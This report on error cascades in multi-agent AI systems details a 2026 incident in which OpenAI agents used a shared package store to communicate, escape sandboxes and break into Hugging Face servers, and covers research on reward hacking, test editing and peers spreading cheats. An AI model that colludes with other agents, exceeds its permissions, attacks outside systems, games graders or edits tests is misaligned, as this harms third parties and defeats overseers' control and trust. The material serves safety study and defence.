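If a message contains a blocked claim, the layer returns the message to its sender with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it. After a fixed number of failed attempts, the layer removes the claim and delivers the rest, so that two agents cannot get stuck in an endless exchange.

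The record stores which agent made each claim, when, and which other claims support or contradict it. An investigator who finds a wrong payment, for example, can follow these links back to the agent that first gave the wrong amount, then forward to everything else that relied on that amount. The software can also build such a record from old logs, which would help after a failure in a team that never had the safeguard.

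In its fast mode, the layer kept the error out of the final output in an average of 89 per cent of runs across nine combinations of framework and type of error, though the rate was 58.3 per cent in the worst combination. The balanced and strict modes averaged 93 and 94 per cent. When agents instead reviewed their own messages before sending them, the average was 32 per cent.

| Safeguard | Final output free of the error (%) | Free of the error and usable (%) | Tokens per good result | Seconds per good result |
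|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32 | 32 | 12,749 | 92 |
| Claim tracing, fast | 89 | 88 | 21,227 | 150 |
| Claim tracing, balanced | 93 | 91 | 30,844 | 180 |
| Claim tracing, strict | 94 | 93 | 57,610 | 218 |
| Filter on whole messages (AGrail) | 79 | 11 | 19,902 | 99 |

Tokens are the word fragments that models process and produce, and companies usually pay by the token. Strict mode uses almost three times as many tokens as fast mode and gives five more clean runs in a hundred. The extra expense could be worth it for a bank transfer but hardly for a meeting summary. The last row shows why the third column is needed. AGrail, an existing safeguard that judges each message as a whole, kept most outputs free of the error largely by preventing the team from finishing.

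The researchers also removed parts of the layer one at a time. Without any defence, 2.2 per cent of runs ended free of the error. When the layer identified false claims but did not block or return them, the figure rose only to 3.1 per cent, and the agents used nearly five times as many tokens as with no defence.

The quality of its references limits how well the layer works. The researchers wrote a knowledge base for their tasks, and a company would need its own. The layer would also have to cover every route between agents, because one that reads only messages would have missed the empty file that misled the agents in the AI Village.

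### A chain in which errors shrank

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues found in *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) that errors became less common as more agents worked on an answer. A hallucination is a fluent statement that the facts do not support. The researchers asked agents about ten topics, such as photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. The first agent answered the question, and each later agent received the question and all the earlier answers and wrote a new version. The researchers did 250 runs with two agents and 250 with three.

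Software scored each answer for hallucination by splitting it into single claims, comparing each claim with a list of verified facts, and combining the result with a language model's judgement. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last in the three-agent chains, and from 0.413 to 0.345 in the two-agent chains.

The researchers also matched claims between consecutive answers to see what happened to them. The next agent corrected 35.2 per cent of the claims, made 19.4 per cent less wrong, kept 21.3 per cent as they were and made 7.3 per cent worse. Another 11.4 per cent disappeared, and 3.8 per cent had been correct until the next agent distorted or needlessly removed them.

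Some of the improvement therefore came from leaving out claims. The scoring method rewards this because it counts a claim as unsupported if it has no close match in the list of facts, so an agent can lower the score by deleting a true but obscure detail. Factual accuracy, measured separately, fell slightly from 0.789 to 0.769. A single agent with retrieved documents had a worse hallucination score than the chain, at 0.352, but a better accuracy of 0.815. For someone who wants a complete and correct answer, adding documents seems more useful than adding agents.

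Another part of the improvement may come from the change of model between positions. The chains used GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B. Each model's average score matches the average for one position, which implies that in the main runs GPT-5.3 always went first and LLaMA always went third. LLaMA might have scored well in any position.

A smaller comparison by Jamshidi and colleagues helps to separate the effect of revising earlier answers from that of switching to another model. They ran the three models in all six orders, and the final scores ranged from 0.263 to 0.338 (lower is better). The two orders that ended with GPT-5.3 scored worst, at 0.326 and 0.338, but both were still better than the 0.422 GPT-5.3 had scored when it went first. Revision thus seems to explain somewhat more than half of the drop in the main runs, and the switch to another model the rest.

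### Why errors grew in one study and shrank in the other

The tasks differed in whether an agent could detect the error from general knowledge. Any large model has been trained on a great deal of text about photosynthesis, so the second agent can often recognise the first one's mistake. The false statement that Xie and colleagues followed through six frameworks was about the project's own circumstances, so general knowledge could not show that it was false. The same is true of the $14,000 repair bill. Adding three more agents to the claims team would not help unless one of them opened the original document.

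The errors also had different origins. Jamshidi and colleagues studied mistakes that the models made on their own, while Xie and colleagues inserted errors deliberately and, in most tests, made them look credible. When they instead stated a false claim plainly, it reached the final output in fewer than 12 per cent of runs in nearly every setting. Ordinary teams evidently filter out some errors but are more likely to miss those that look credible.

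The agents' jobs also differed. In the hallucination study, every agent had the original question and wrote a complete new answer, so each could start afresh. In frameworks such as MetaGPT, a programmer agent turns a design it receives into code. It has little reason to check whether the design rests on a false premise, and doing so would often fall outside its role.

Finally, the average share of false claims and the spread of a single false claim can move in opposite directions on the same run. For example, a first answer might contain ten claims, four of them false. Later agents correct two of the false claims and delete a third, but all of them repeat the fourth. The share of false claims falls from 40 per cent to 11 per cent, so the team has improved on the first measure. But by the measure in *From Spark to Fire*, which follows one claim, the error has spread to every agent. If that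 claim is the amount of a payment, the insurer cares about the second measure rather than the first.

### Which team structures contain errors

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. (They are not the group that studied the 350 models.) In an independent team, agents work separately and the system joins their results without comparing them or taking a vote. A centralised team has an orchestrator, a decentralised team has peers that debate, and a hybrid team has an orchestrator and some contact between peers. They tested 260 combinations of structure, model and benchmark, using models up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and gave teams and single agents the same total computing budget.

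The study is best known for its error amplification factors of 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. These factors estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, not how many more mistakes a team makes. Measured by failed tasks, the teams' error rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times a single agent's. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* cites the amplification factors beside its theorem about the probability of failure, which they don't measure. Teams in which something checks the work still did better on both measures.

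These averages hide large differences between tasks. The table gives success rates for four of the six benchmarks, rounded and averaged over models.

| Task | Single agent (%) | Independent (%) | Centralised (%) | Decentralised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 63 | 61 |
| Finding information on the web | 32 | 21 | 32 | 35 |
| Office tasks with many tools | 63 | 56 | 62 | 66 |
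| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 28 | 33 |

Financial analysis tasks are easy to divide among agents. One agent can study regulatory filings while others look at news or accounts, and an orchestrator can combine their findings. The centralised team failed on 37 per cent of these tasks, compared with 65 per cent for the single agent.

The Minecraft tasks cannot usefully be divided among agents, because each action depends on the result of the last. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall, although only the crafting needed an agent. The team used its budget on messages. Every kind of team did much worse than a single agent.

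Kim and colleagues conclude that a single agent tends to do better than a team when the steps must follow in sequence, when the task needs many tools, and when the agent alone already succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. They attribute the last finding to coordination overhead, which stays the same while the room for improvement shrinks. The 45 per cent threshold is only a tendency, since a single agent succeeded 63 per cent of the time on the office tasks and the decentralised team still did slightly better.

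The study's statistical model explains only about 37 per cent of the variation in performance, though it picked the best structure for 87 per cent of the held-out configurations. Giving teams and single agents equal computing budgets also puts teams at a disadvantage, since companies often use several agents so that they can use more computing on a problem. Current models succeed on many more tasks than those of 2025. If teams still help less as single agents improve, fewer jobs should now justify a team on accuracy alone.

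The finding on centralised teams seems to conflict with *From Spark to Fire*, where errors that started at the orchestrator reached everyone. Both results can hold if most errors start with workers. An orchestrator would then catch many small mistakes but occasionally cause a very large one.

### Predicting where an error will do damage

A company could look for weak points in its team of agents by introducing an error in each place and running the whole team each time, but this soon becomes expensive. Yu and colleagues propose a shortcut, REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), which measures how each agent responds to errors and uses this to predict how the whole team will respond.

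The experiments run the team twice on the same question, once normally and once with an error in one agent's input. A language model acting as an observer then scores how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs. It scores four kinds of difference separately, including factual errors and hallucinations.

From many such pairs, REPA estimates two tables of numbers for every agent. One, *A*, describes how changes in other agents' messages alter what this agent reads, and the other, *M*, how changes in what it reads alter what it writes. For two agents in a chain, an initial change *z* leads to a predicted change in the final output of

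*ŷ* = *M*₂ · *A*₂ · *M*₁ · *A*₁ · *z*

In a simplified example with single numbers instead of tables, the first agent passes on 80 per cent of a change and the second passes on half of what it receives, so 40 per cent reaches the output. When an error can reach the output by several routes, REPA adds up their contributions.

REPA predicts how much the output changes, not the chance that the answer is wrong. The researchers ranked different combinations of team, error and location by predicted change and compared this ranking with the measured one. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.84. A simpler method, which predicted the final change directly from the initial one and ignored the agents in between, averaged 0.47. REPA was only slightly better than the simpler method at predicting the size of the change, with an average error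 of 0.23 against 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. It can therefore help a company decide which weak point to fix first, but not whether the team is safe enough to use.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether REPA helps with repairs. They disabled one or two agents in each team, which then returned only a notice that no answer was available. Accuracy fell from 0.32 to 0.17. Each repair method could then restore a single agent. REPA chose the agent whose work had deteriorated by more than its inputs could explain, and restoring that agent raised accuracy to about 0.31. Choosing the agent whose output had changed most worked less well, because an agent's output also changes greatly when it receives nothing useful.

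This kind of fault was easy to find, because an agent that returns a notice is much easier to notice than one that confidently misreads a bill. REPA also needed a record of the same task from a healthy run. In a more practical test with no disabled agents, giving retrieved documents to one agent selected by REPA raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over giving none, and used 16 per cent more tokens. Giving the documents to every agent used far more tokens, and was more accurate with two of the three models but less accurate with the largest.

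The correlation of 0.84 in the prediction experiment is less reliable because the researchers gave the observer information about the error they had introduced, along with an instruction to ignore it. If the observer used the information anyway, its scores may be biased toward the expected result. All the teams also ran on Qwen models, so it is unclear how well the method works for teams that mix models from several companies.

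### Detecting a cascade while it spreads

*CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that tracks how strongly agents influence one another, whereas claim tracing looks at what they say. After each turn, the detector estimates how much one agent's activity helps predict another's, beyond what the second agent's own history predicts. It makes separate estimates for messages, shared memory, tools and the execution of actions. It raises an alarm when influence is growing and previously separate patterns of influence begin to merge, either abruptly or over several turns.

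The researchers tested CASPIAN on recorded runs from four frameworks, and most of the runs contained a deliberate attack. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, it detected 79.0 per cent of cascades overall, and 74.3 per cent within five turns of the start. Given only the messages, it detected 61.2 per cent, so the other channels held much of the evidence. On AutoGen, it detected 86.8 per cent, while a language model that read the complete record after each run detected 71.3 per cent.

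When cascades are rare, a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent can mean that most alarms are false. If one run in a hundred contained a cascade, then in 10,000 runs the detector would find 79 of the 100 cascades and raise 495 false alarms, so only about one alarm in seven would be real. Pausing a run at each alarm might be acceptable if a second check could quickly clear the false ones. Sending all 574 alarms to a person would recreate the problem of the claims manager who approves everything.

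### Use outside the laboratory

Claim tracing, REPA and CASPIAN have so far been research projects. Xie and colleagues and Yu and colleagues tested their methods on benchmark questions and small tasks, and Venkatesh and colleagues used benchmark scenarios. None of the three groups reports a trial in a working business. Orchestrators are in everyday use, for example in coding tools, but the evidence that they limit the spread of errors comes from the benchmarks of Kim and colleagues.

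Real teams would be harder to protect for at least two reasons. First, their tasks run for longer and leave behind files, database entries and payments, which correcting a message does not undo. Xie and colleagues leave longer tasks with tools to future work. Second, the methods need to know which agents can affect one another. Xie and colleagues assume a fixed graph of connections between agents, REPA follows the designers' workflow, and CASPIAN starts from a map of possible connections. OpenAI had no such map in July 2026, when goals as well as information spread among agents that it believed were isolated.

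## The Hugging Face incident: how isolated agents began to work together

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that people upload. From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into its servers during a test. Nobody had told them to, and OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. They had found one another through a shared store of software packages, where agents had been leaving messages since May.

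### Notes in a software store

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, many training runs used the same login for the store, so an agent in one run could read what an agent in another had saved.

On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to fill in a spreadsheet using documents it could not open without internet access. It looked for a way to reach the internet through the store, failed, and accidentally left a file there. Four days later, another agent was missing a protein database file. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file and left a note in the store asking for it, although its reasoning suggests that it expected no answer.

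From 13 May, other agents exploring the store came across such notes and added their own, which the shared login already allowed them to do. By the end of May, agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, partly by using information that others had posted. By the end of June, they had administrator rights over the store.

On 4 July the store crashed because of the volume of agent activity. OpenAI's engineers rebuilt it over the next two days, blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator rights, and removed the shared login from new runs. The rebuild also erased the message board, though the people leading the response did not yet understand what the board was or why it mattered.

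The public first heard about the notes on 5 August, when two OpenAI employees spoke at the Black Hat security conference. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, reported that a model had created several copies of itself, which then cooperated. According to the technical report, however, OpenAI had started the runs separately, and agents in them discovered one another afterwards. A company that tracked only the helpers its agents launched would have missed this group.

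### Six days in July

Testing resumed on 7 July with ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat.

By 17:00 (UTC) on 8 July, some agents were exchanging messages through the store again. At about 23:00, an agent that didn't know about the first board started a second by posting a request for ideas, having concluded that its task was impossible. The agent used a feature of the store that required only the permissions for installing software. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the second board.

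On 9 July, agents regained broad internet access through further unknown flaws in the store and took over someone else's test application on a cloud service. The next day, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins exposed online and posted them on the board. Early on 11 July, the same agent used a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's software to read files on its servers, and that afternoon another agent ran its own commands there. By the end, agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

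At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that the investigators identified as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators suspect that an outside process killed them but do not know which. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

When OpenAI (2026) first described the incident on 21 July, it said its models had combined several flaws to obtain test answers, but did not mention that agents had cooperated. In a September update to *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company still rated the intrusion the most severe activity of its kind that it had found. It added that it had first treated the incident mainly as a security problem, and had since come to see that the models were resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

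### What the investigators could see

Three investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from the company. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents in the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on the public model GPT-5.6 Sol.

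The investigators worked from a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' written reasoning. They had started with about 285 transcripts, but these covered only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity, so OpenAI supplied the rest for their third visit. To check that the larger set was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and found a definite or likely author for 99 of them.

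Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident, read most of them. It made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They saw no sign that it lied to them but could not rule this out. The figure of 700 attackers depends on the model's judgement, but most of the evidence for the figure of 1,200 came from a simple text search. At least 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently only in small tests.

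The investigation's agreed scope excluded the events in training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise. The account of 8 to 13 July therefore has independent support, but readers largely have to rely on OpenAI for May and June and for how the behaviour arose.

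### From visible traces to assigned work

The store did not keep its users' activity separate, so an agent looking through it could see which packages others had fetched. Some agents realised from this that other agents were using the store too. Biologists call coordination through traces left in a shared environment "stigmergy", a term they first used to explain how termites build nests. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) describes the same behaviour among language-model agents that share a writable store, even when nobody has asked them to collaborate or told them that the store is shared.

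On the first evening, many messages were questions and requests for help. Agents soon posted more answers and ideas than questions. By 13 July, the board held about 37,000 messages sharing information or ideas, 19,000 questions or requests, 7,000 results and 4,000 messages coordinating work.

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger computing budget. The founder sent its notes to the new agent so that the new agent could take over the research. An agent's knowledge is normally lost when its run ends, but here another agent could continue from the founder's notes.

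The successor began delegating work and became the group's orchestrator, although no designer had given the group one. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of those on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that originated with the successor.

Some of the assigned agents acted as recruiters. They looked for agents near the end of their runs and asked them to try experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks but give the other agents useful information. One agent agreed to such an experiment and then tried to delay it. A peer urged it to keep its promise, arguing that the result could save hundreds of others, and by the end of its reasoning the agent agreed.

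The agents also developed rules for working together. They named owners for shared tasks and posted holds and vetoes, with mixed success. In one case, an agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent could not have reached. But by 13 July it had not found a general way to deceive the test's scoring program. The investigators could not tell how much of the coordination had helped the agents rather than distracted them.

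### How agents took on one another's goals

An idea posted on a shared board can reach every agent at once. In the formula from the previous section, *R* = *k* · *q* · (1 − *c*), *k* is the number of readers. If 500 agents read a post and nothing checks it, *R* exceeds 1 when each reader has more than a 1 in 500 chance of taking up the idea and passing it on. The actual chance was much higher. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent joined in.

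The investigators had a model label the reasons that 100 agents gave in their reasoning as they joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scoring program or information about it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or logins | 66 |
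| An assignment, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely. If they are roughly right, most agents kept their own goal. They were already trying to pass a task they could not solve, and on the board they found a way to pass it that few would have come up with alone. For a smaller number, helping the group became a goal in itself. OpenAI describes agents that stopped looking for what would help with their own task and started collecting logins and access for the "swarm".

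Peers could also overcome an agent's doubts. One agent paused before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because it reasoned that its instructions covered only the test target. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although the second agent had no more authority than the first.

Agents could not be sure who had written a message, because anyone could post under any name. On 13 July, an agent accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an action it had not intended. Agents responded by introducing digital signatures, and at least 19 of them published the keys needed to check their signatures. A signature can show that two messages came from the same author, but not that the author had any right to give orders. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

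Agents sometimes followed their peers without being ordered to. One agent recognised that attacking outside systems went beyond the intended scope, but then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

### The agents that refused

Some agents declined to take part. One saw that others were gaining access to Hugging Face's servers and called this "clearly unethical". Another identified the activity as "infrastructure hacking". OpenAI also reports that some agents took destructive steps to stop a transfer of private data.

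Other refusals concerned a single tactic. One agent suggested emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the board to approve or veto the idea. Another agent vetoed it as social engineering, which means manipulating a person into giving access, and the first agent dropped it. But the first agent had planned to send the email from a system that agents had hijacked, and Wijk and colleagues think the vetoing agent probably joined the attack too.

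None of the agents alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered it. Some of these decided that reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to do it but did not look for one. When hundreds of agents are taking part in an attack, one agent's refusal makes little difference, but a single report to a person could have led OpenAI to stop the runs. An obvious way for agents to report problems seems easy to add, though they would also have to learn to use it.

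### Where the habit came from

OpenAI trains its models to work in teams on some tasks. In those runs, an agent can launch a few helpers and exchange messages with them through an official tool. OpenAI believes that the models carried the habit of working together over to runs in which they had no such tool and were supposed to work alone.

The company investigated by having monitoring models review the agents' reasoning from a training run that contributed to the internal research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level during the run, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. The communication often began when an agent wrote a note as a memory aid or to test a system. Another agent found the note, concluded that other agents were present, and started using the same place to exchange information, and training then reinforced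 this behaviour.

These data show that the habit became more serious during training, but not that it began with the official tool. The internal model was in training while the first message board existed, so its agents may also have learned to use a board by using one. OpenAI could test between the two explanations by training a similar model without the teamwork tasks and checking whether it still left notes for others. Its reports don't describe such a comparison.

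Later research suggests that other models also behave this way. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models from five companies. Five copies of the same model worked in private, each trying to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions after testing only a few inputs. Each copy was scored only on its own predictions. The prompt mentioned a message board but did not ask the copies to use it and did not tell them about one another.

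When all five copies had the same eight functions, GPT-6 Astra posted about 35 messages per run, Google's Gemini 4 Argon posted 29 and GPT-6.1 Sol posted 28. Three Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, posted none. The board helped Argon most, raising its average score from 0.63 to 0.94 out of 1. Sol and Astra each gained about 0.1, and the other models gained little or nothing.

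Models that did better alone generally posted more, but Claude Fable 5.1, which did nearly as well alone as Argon, posted only about five messages per run. Differences in training could explain this, which would fit OpenAI's account, but the experiment did not test it. The models that learned from one another posted more when their tasks overlapped and least when they could test the most inputs themselves. In July, too, most of the agents that turned to others could not make progress alone.

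In this experiment, the prompt had offered the board, so posting broke no rule. In a version closer to the incident, the researchers removed the board and left a shared folder that the instructions did not mention. The folder held only a note from an invented agent asking for data, and some agents still communicated through it.

Clearing stray notes out of shared systems might prevent some of this contact, but it is unlikely to be enough at OpenAI's scale, because tens of thousands of agents are running and any one of them can start the contact again by writing a message. The rebuild in early July erased every note, and agents were writing to one another again two days later.

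### Isolation as a fail-safe

OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet, and the company had given the agents in these tests no way to message one another. But the sandboxes could all reach the same store, which could connect to the internet to download packages. Both forms of isolation therefore depended on this one service, and when the agents found flaws in it, they were able to communicate with one another and reach the internet.

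This arrangement did not fail safe, because the sandboxes stayed connected to the store when its protections failed. A safer design might give each run its own read-only copy of the packages it needs. If something went wrong with the copy, the agent would lack some software but remain isolated from other agents.

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) examined publicly available systems for testing agents and found a similar gap in one of them, where separate containers (a lightweight form of sandbox) could pass messages to each other through ordinary tools. The researchers supplied the other container's address, so they showed that a channel existed but not that agents would find it.

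OpenAI announced several changes to its isolation and training in August. The table shows how far each had got by then.

| Remedy | Status | Evidence in OpenAI's reports |
|---|---|---|
| No shared login for the store in new runs | In place since early July | Agents built a new board on 8 July without it |
| No access to the store from research sandboxes | In place since the response to the incident | Closes this channel, but not others |
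| Separate virtual-machine sandboxes for high-risk code | Required, with further isolation under way | No test results |
| Two independent network layers | Partly in place | No test results |
| Regular automated attacks on OpenAI's own defences | First assessments under way | No results |
| Training agents to distrust unauthorised instructions | In development | No results |

The technical report lists the security measures under the heading "Changes made", but several were still in progress. Only the removal of the shared login had been tested in practice, and it did not stop the agents. Removing a credential closes a channel only if there is no other way to access it, and the agents no longer needed the login because they could write to the store with the permissions for installing software.

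The two network layers are more promising. One set of controls covers the sandbox and another covers the surrounding group of computers, so an agent that gets past the first still faces the second. How much this helps depends on whether the layers can fail together. If each had a 1 in 100 chance of failing and the failures were independent, both would fail in 1 case in 10,000. If both relied on the same flawed software, the second layer would add almost no protection. OpenAI recognises this and calls for independent controls. It also says it is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes share, which deals most directly with what went wrong in July.

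### Training agents to distrust instructions

OpenAI concluded that its agents are not careful enough about whom they work with. In August it was building training tasks to teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions. For example, an agent might receive a message from an unknown peer telling it to attack another system, and training would reward it for ignoring the message and continuing with the user's request.

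OpenAI also wants its models to follow a legitimate orchestrator, whose message may be word for word the same as a stranger's, so the agent needs to know where a message came from. The harness could show this by marking messages from the official tool in a way that other agents cannot imitate. Without such a mark, training could make agents refuse orders they should follow. Strict obedience is also risky. The GPT-5 teams did very badly after researchers told one agent to accept whatever its peers said.

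An agent that ignored every order from a stranger might still have joined the attack. Only 25 of the 100 agents in the table of reasons mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. Most of the others could have joined because of information on the board, such as a working login or news of a successful break-in. OpenAI is developing other training tasks that address this risk more directly, by teaching agents to stay within their original task and permissions when they encounter exposed logins or persuasive peers.

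Better instructions may also help. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often agents attacked outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when agents ran with the harness and standing instructions from OpenAI's public products. OpenAI does not mention a message board in its description of these tests, so it is unclear whether the improvement would hold under pressure from hundreds of other agents.

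The experiments from November do not settle whether the remedies work. Eichhorn and colleagues found that newer OpenAI models were still among the most likely to communicate, but they did so on a board offered in the prompt, where cooperation may be what a user wants. Researchers could test the new training by placing an order from an unknown agent in an unauthorised channel and counting how many agents obey it.

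## Reward hacking: cheating on impossible tasks and the remedies

Most of the agents that gathered on the message board in July 2026 had tasks they could not pass honestly, and they kept looking for other ways to pass. OpenAI's training had already rewarded this behavior.

### How training reinforces a cheat

Developers train agents partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the high-scoring attempts. If the grader checks only the result, a cheat that produces the right result scores as well as honest work.

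OpenAI gives an example from the training that preceded the incident. An agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to the hidden library and compare the outputs with those of its own version. The agent found a flaw in this setup that let it access the original library, which it copied into its submission. The copy earned a reward, so training reinforced the copying.

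Training reinforces cheating most strongly on tasks that nobody can solve. Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common training method, takes a group of attempts at the same task, subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score, and divides the result by the standard deviation. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a task, and two of them are cheats that fool the grader. If 50 of the honest attempts also pass, each pass, honest or not, gets a value of about 1. If the task is impossible, all 98 honest attempts fail and each cheat gets a value of 7. Training on the impossible task therefore reinforces only the cheats, and reinforces each one about seven times as strongly.

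In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) used this method to train four small open models on hard programming problems. The grader used for training was easy to fool. A stricter grader recorded which passes were genuine, but its results did not affect the training. The models had learned about the testing software from documents in an earlier stage of training, and their instructions did not mention cheating. Over 500 training steps, all four models started passing the weak grader more often than the strict one, and known cheats accounted for most of the difference.

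When OpenAI reviewed the agents' reasoning from the training runs behind the incident, it found that cheating had increased as training went on. The agents usually looked up answers on public websites or in a project's version history. One agent went further. Its task was to give a post on a practice social media site a particular time, but the site had no way to set one. The agent gained administrator rights on its machine, changed the time directly and received a reward. OpenAI says it is hard to draw a line between cheating and acceptable shortcuts in training, because it often wants agents to find shortcuts.

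### The impossible tasks behind the incident

ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI was running in July, has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's many attempts. The test's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task.

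This is strong evidence that agents turned to the board when they were stuck, but it does not show that all 198 tasks are impossible. Some may just be too hard for current models.

Participation in the board also rose with reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much an agent may reason about its task. OpenAI concludes that persistence can amplify misbehaviour. But agents that work longer also have more time to come across the board, so the rise does not show that they were more willing to cheat at any given moment. Comparing agents after equal amounts of work would help separate the two explanations.

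OpenAI and the outside investigators differ on what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were trying to find the solutions online. NIST, the US standards institute, calls this kind of cheating "solution contamination", in which an agent solves a test with information it was not meant to have.

Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to understand the scoring program. Within hours of starting the board, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates the hidden text that proves success, and could produce it for any task. They held back because, from reading the paper that describes the test, they expected a model to read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not obtained the text through the specified weakness. They hoped that other ExploitGym runs stored on Hugging Face would show how the scoring worked.

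As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never put this check in place. The agents could have passed by submitting the text they already had.

The reasons agents gave for joining the attack fit both accounts, since most agents mentioned both the scoring program and solutions or earlier attempts. OpenAI's account fits the first evening, when agents asked the board for public material about the tests. The investigators' account better explains why agents that could already produce the right text went on to attack another company.

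The two readings call for different precautions. Putting the answers out of reach should stop an agent whose only goal is to get them. An agent whose goal is to pass a checker has an incentive to attack the checker, and a stricter checker could strengthen that incentive.

### Impossible tasks made on purpose

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often agents cheat on impossible tasks when they work alone, which the incident does not show. It takes programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and changes the tests to contradict the written requirements. In one version, a single expected answer is wrong, as if a test of addition required 2 + 2 to equal 5. In the other, the tests require two different answers to the same problem, such as both 4 and 5. The instructions tell the agent to stop and explain if it finds such a fault, so an agent that passes the tests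 has cheated.

GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the realistic software repairs whose tests contained one wrong answer and 54 per cent of those whose tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9 per cent of the short, self-contained problems whose tests contained one wrong answer. Some agents edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. Others wrote programs that recognised a test and returned the expected answer.

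Repeated failure made cheating somewhat more likely. When agents could resubmit after seeing which tests had failed, the average cheating rate on contradictory repairs rose from 33 to 38 per cent. The same feedback raised honest performance on the original tasks from 80 to 83 per cent, so removing it would lower honest performance as well as cheating.

All these tasks were impossible, but agents cheated more often on the ones whose original versions were easy. This seems to conflict with the pattern in July, but an agent has to understand a program to some extent even to cheat on it, and the easy tasks took less work to understand.

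### What a team adds

Few experiments have tested whether reward hacking spreads between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites three earlier studies, all from 2026, and adds 17 experiments based on ImpossibleBench problems. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent worked on its own copy of a problem with one faulty test. The instructions forbade code written to suit particular tests, and told agents to write ABORT and explain if they could not do the task as specified. In the team experiments, agents could also open a shared record of code their teammates had submitted. Software usually labelled this code "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it did not.

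| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated (%) |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7 |
| A record containing only honest work | 4 |
| A record containing an accepted cheat | 94 |
| An accepted cheat, and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68 |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34 |

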